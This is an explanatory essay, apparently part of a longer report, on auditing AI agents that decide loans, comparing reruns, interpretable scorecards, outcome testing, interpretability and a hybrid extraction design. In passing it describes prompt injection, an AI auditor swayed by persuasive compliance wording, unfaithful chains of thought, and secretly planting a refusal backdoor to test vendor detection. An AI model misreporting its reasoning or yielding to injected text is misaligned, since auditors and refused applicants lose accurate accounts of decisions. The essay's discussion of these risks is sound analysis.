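A full decision record contains a credit file, an address, an employer and perhaps remarks about other people. The bank has to protect these data and eventually delete them without changing the log. A common solution is to store the personal data separately in encrypted form and put only their fingerprints in the chain. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The bank should add random characters to short entries, such as a date of birth, before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could try every possible date until one matched.

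Masking names and addresses protects applicants' privacy from curious staff, but it can make a rerun unreliable, because the agent may respond differently to "[ADDRESS]" than to a real address. The bank can give most readers a masked copy and keep the encrypted original for reruns.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft would require keeping them longer, until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. The bank should preserve access to the model for as long as it keeps the logs, because otherwise it will hold records of decisions it can no longer rerun.

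At half a megabyte per record, 100,000 applications a year take up 50 gigabytes, which costs little to store. Reruns cost more. At 10 cents per run, the forty runs in the test above cost 4 euros, so testing every application would cost 400,000 euros a year and testing a random thousand would cost 4,000. It therefore makes sense to record every decision in full but rerun only a random sample and the refusals that applicants contest. Logging can also slow a system down, as the ISO/IEC draft points out, although this matters less for a loan decision than for a vehicle.

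Reasoning that the vendor withholds is a harder problem than any of these costs. If the bank receives only a summary of the agent's chain of thought, it should label it as a summary so that no auditor mistakes it for the original. The missing text can also prevent the auditor from rerunning the agent exactly from a middle step, because the agent's state at step 3 includes the reasoning from steps 1 and 2. Some vendors return that reasoning in encrypted form, which the bank can't read but can store and send back to the model. Without the encrypted reasoning, the auditor has to restart from the application, using the stored tool results and the altered credit file. This still tests whether the missed payments mattered, but the agent may take a different route before it reaches them, so she will need more runs to get an equally precise answer.

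## Should consequential decisions be left to models that can be read directly?

If the bank replaced its lending agent with a short scorecard, it could skip most of the reruns, because anyone could score a different credit file by hand. Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use readable models when the stakes are high. She thinks explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm.

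### Three rules for predicting an arrest

One argument for this view also appears in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* by Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024). If an explanation of a model were complete and people could understand it, they could use it to make the decisions and discard the model. Any other explanation must be wrong about some cases or leave something out.

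This argument works well against explanations that stand in for the whole model, such as a small tree that imitates an agent. It doesn't apply to narrower claims. For example, "Without the missed payments, the agent refuses in 3 of 20 runs instead of 19" can be true even though a bank couldn't use that statement in place of the agent to decide on loans.

Rudin's best-known evidence on accuracy concerns COMPAS, the risk tool for defendants. An algorithm searched for a short list of rules and found one that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

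- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicts no arrest for everybody else. On records from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Readers can see that it uses age and sex, and they may well object to that. In slides from 2021, Rudin adds the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. A published formula would have let him redo the calculation, though it wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

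Credit records are also tables of meaningful columns. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) cites work by Dessain and others in which some readable models performed very well at a low "cost of explainability". *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, argues that complex models sometimes perform better, and that banks should be allowed to use some of them despite their limited explainability, with adequate safeguards. Both can be right, since the gain from complexity depends on the data. A bank can measure that gain by testing a scorecard and a complex model on the same past loans.

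The gain is usually much larger for text and images, because a single word or pixel means little on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin's examples include a computer vision network that shows similar parts of training pictures as the reasons for its answer. People can judge the comparison, but they can't read how the network measures similarity. In an article for GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, Seonkyu Jeong proposes building constraints into a network's structure. A rule that more missed payments can never lower the refusal score would prevent some absurd decisions, but it wouldn't make billions of parameters readable.

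### What finance professionals put first

Between April and November 2025, Evite and colleagues asked twenty finance professionals to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings. The participants mostly described minimum requirements, rather than giving up some accuracy for explainability or the reverse. They considered a system that gave wrong answers or broke the rules unacceptable, however easy it was to understand. Ease of understanding decided whether staff would use an acceptable system and could defend its output, while cost and speed limited what was practical.

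Explainability was also part of compliance. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial firm would not get approval without it. Some participants accepted lower accuracy in return for a model they could explain, but this trade-off seems to arise mainly among models that are already good enough to use.

One developer used a black-box model and unusual data, such as app logins and cash-machine use, to pre-approve customers at a bank in Asia. The bank's credit card base grew by 40%. Because the project introduced new data as well as a black box, the growth doesn't show how much the bank would have given up by using a readable model. A scorecard using the same new data might have produced much of the same growth. The developer also had trouble defending the model inside the bank. His colleagues were used to regression coefficients and couldn't understand the SHAP charts, so he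 translated the charts by hand into descriptions of how each input affected the score.

The interviews are useful for such details, but they don't reliably show how common these views are. The researchers recruited people through their own network, social media and referrals, mostly in Europe, and nobody could verify the participants' accounts. The ranking also measured how much people valued explanations they could understand, which is different from valuing true ones, since a plausible refusal letter can be easy to understand and still be false.

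### A case for limiting deployment

In *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Guo, Wu and Yiu compare explanation methods with six regulatory frameworks from Europe, the United States, Asia and the Bank for International Settlements. They conclude that the methods can't meet the frameworks' requirements for systems based on language models, and call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". They demand either fundamental advances in interpretability or limits on deployment that match what current methods can do.

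Their evidence is that exact SHAP takes too much computation when every token is an input, that LIME's rankings change between runs, and that chains of thought often omit what influenced the answer. These failures are real, but they don't justify the word "cannot". A bank can apply SHAP to ten facts instead of a thousand tokens, and it can give LIME more altered copies of the input. Because chains of thought can leave out real influences, a bank shouldn't offer the model's own account as proof, but it may not need to. In CK's case, the Court of Justice was open to a simple statement of what would have changed the result. A bank can test such a statement by rerunning its agent, without any of the three methods.

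Guo and colleagues have a stronger case when an agent reads free text. A bank can test the effect of missed payments because somebody thought to test it. But an agent reading an applicant's three-page letter might respond to a phrase that nobody would think to change. The bank could then give two tested reasons for a refusal and still miss the main one, even though American lenders have to state the principal reasons. Current methods arguably can't guarantee finding the right reasons for such an agent's decisions.

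The paper also mentions that 72% of British financial firms use AI and that Americans owe over 5 trillion dollars in consumer credit. Neither figure measures how many loans language models decide. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that most AI in finance is used internally to raise productivity, and that firms seem cautious about critical applications. If so, limits on lending agents would disrupt banks less now than after banks had come to depend on those agents.

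Some regulators already set limits of this kind. According to Pérez-Cruz and his co-authors, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates doesn't consider a third-party model fit for purpose if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it. They suggest a softer approach for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates. A minimum limits the damage from errors that nobody can explain, but there is no obvious equivalent for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to approve a loan.

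Guo and colleagues examine six counterarguments. Two of them, outcome-based regulation and hybrid architectures, offer a bank alternatives to keeping language models out of lending altogether.

### Judging a system by its results

Michael Hsu ran the OCC, a US bank supervisor, from May 2021 to February 2025. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, he argues that people trust conventional models because, as with a mechanical watch, they can take one apart and repair the broken piece. He wants supervisors of generative AI to ask whether a bank can see enough to find and fix a failure, even if nobody understands the network.

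His main example splits a money-laundering investigation into ten fixed prompts. The language model summarises the transaction, marks each warning sign as true or false, lists missing customer information and then recommends whether to file a report. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can find and rewrite the prompt that caused the problem.

This is a useful way to locate faults, but a reviewer can't check all ten outputs equally well. She can compare a true-or-false answer with the transaction. But another prompt asks for a risk score and its five main drivers with percentages, and those percentages are only the model's own description of how it reached the score. Hsu acknowledges that stated reasoning can be unfaithful, and warns that chains of prompts can become brittle and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a document acts as an instruction to the model.

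*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends evaluating the whole system with performance measures, expert review, analysis of traces and monitoring after launch. Such tests can show a bank how often its agent approves bad loans, whether errors are more common in some groups, and whether an update made things worse, without the bank having to trust the agent's explanations. *ReguSim* (2026), a simulation of trading and market surveillance, illustrates the risk of relying on such explanations. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model acting as an auditor, wrongly accepted more trades when reasoning and compliance language was added to the accompanying text, even though the trades themselves were unchanged. Explicit checking reduced these errors. The experiment doesn't establish that persuasive style caused them, and the finding is specific to that model.

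Good test results don't explain why an applicant was refused. Suppose two agents each decide the same 10,000 test applications and each gets 300 wrong. If they make no errors in common, they disagree about 600 people, whose loans depend on which agent the bank uses. A refused applicant can't learn from a 3% error rate whether her refusal was an error or which fact she should dispute. *3 Ways To Limit Risks Of Black-Box AI In Financial Services* (Naimon and Stapleton, 2024) quotes a speech in which Hsu, then still a supervisor, raised the applicant's question: "Why was I denied?"

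### Waiting for a look inside

Researchers might eventually answer her question by reading the network itself. Hsu cites an April 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that a true "MRI for AI" was five years away. The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives an idea of what such a tool could do. When researchers swapped "Texas" for "California" in an internal step, the answer changed too, which was evidence that the step was a cause of the answer.

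For the loan, they would look for an internal feature that is active when an applicant lives in a poor district. They would switch it off and run the application many times. If the refusal rate fell from 95% to 40%, and switching off other features of similar strength had little effect, that would be good evidence that the agent used the district. This test could reveal the district's influence even when changing the address does not, because the agent may infer the district from the applicant's employer and her child's school.

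If the refusal rate didn't change, the agent could still be using the district, because the information may be spread over features nobody has found. The label "poor district" is also the researchers' interpretation, and the feature might respond to any mention of rent. Even for the question about a state capital, the tracing left much of the computation unexplained.

An auditor would need the exact version of the model that made the decision, the means to run it, permission to read and change the values passing between its layers, and a set of identified features for that version. A bank that rents its model usually has none of this. In a British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties.

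The vendor could run the tests for the auditor, but she would then have to trust its report. To check the vendor's method, she could have someone else secretly train a copy of the model to refuse applicants from one district, then see whether the vendor detects it. These checks don't help an applicant who needs a reason for a decision this year.

### A language model reads, a scorecard decides

The bank could also keep the language model for reading documents and take the decision away from it. In this mixed design, the language model extracts four facts from the application and the credit file. An ordinary program then adds up points from a published scorecard and approves the loan at 60 points or more. The applicant's result might look like this:

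| Fact | Extracted value | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 31% | 20 | 30 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of card limit used | 85% | 5 | 20 |
| Total | | 45 | 100 |

The bank can explain exactly how these four facts led to the refusal. Compared with a perfect applicant, she lost 30 points for missed payments, 15 for card use and 10 for debt. SHAP with that baseline would give the same numbers, because the scorecard only adds points and has no combined effects to divide between factors. The bank can also state which changes would have altered the decision. She would have received 15 points for payment history with only one missed payment, and 20 for card use with less than half of her limit in use. Either change would have raised her score to 60. Reducing her debt payments below 30%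 of income would have raised it only to 55.

A program has to add up the scorecard, because if the bank pasted it into the agent's instructions, the language model would be interpreting the rules that are supposed to bind it. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, warn that the output of a model in that position can appear to follow the rules when it doesn't. The language model can still write the letter, much as Geng and colleagues recommend, if somebody checks the letter against the table.

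Now suppose the credit file lists two missed payments, but a note further down says that the card company recorded one of them by mistake. The language model extracts "2" anyway. The correct number is 1, so the applicant should have had 60 points and received the loan. The letter tells her that two missed payments lowered her score by 30 points, which is arithmetically correct but based on the wrong count. An auditor who recalculates the score gets 45 again, and a SHAP chart of the scorecard looks normal, so the auditor can find the error only by opening the credit file.

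Such errors could be common even with a good language model. If it gets each fact right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all four facts right in about 96% of applications (0.99⁴). About 3,900 in every 100,000 applications would then have at least one wrong fact, though many of these errors won't change the decision.

Still, these errors are much easier to audit than an agent's reasons. The number of missed payments has a correct value that a person can look up, so the auditor doesn't need to know why the language model wrote "2". She can check the extracted facts in 300 random applications against the documents, and would expect to find errors in about twelve. The bank can help by storing the passage each fact came from, and by using an ordinary program instead of the language model wherever the credit agency supplies the data in fixed fields. It can also show applicants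 the extracted facts before it decides. They will probably correct mistakes that hurt them, but they have less reason to report mistakes in their favour, so the bank still needs its own checks.

The design works only if the language model extracts only facts. If one line of the scorecard rated job security as low, medium or high, the model would have to make a judgement, and the applicant's address could influence it. The auditor can test for this by changing only the address and repeating the extraction. Every fact that doesn't depend on where the applicant lives, such as the number of missed payments, should stay the same.

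A scorecard also leaves out anything it has no line for. A hospital letter explaining why the applicant missed the payments won't affect her score. The bank could add a line for documented illness or send such cases to a loan officer. If it had the language model judge whether her explanation was convincing, part of the decision would again depend on a model that nobody can read directly.
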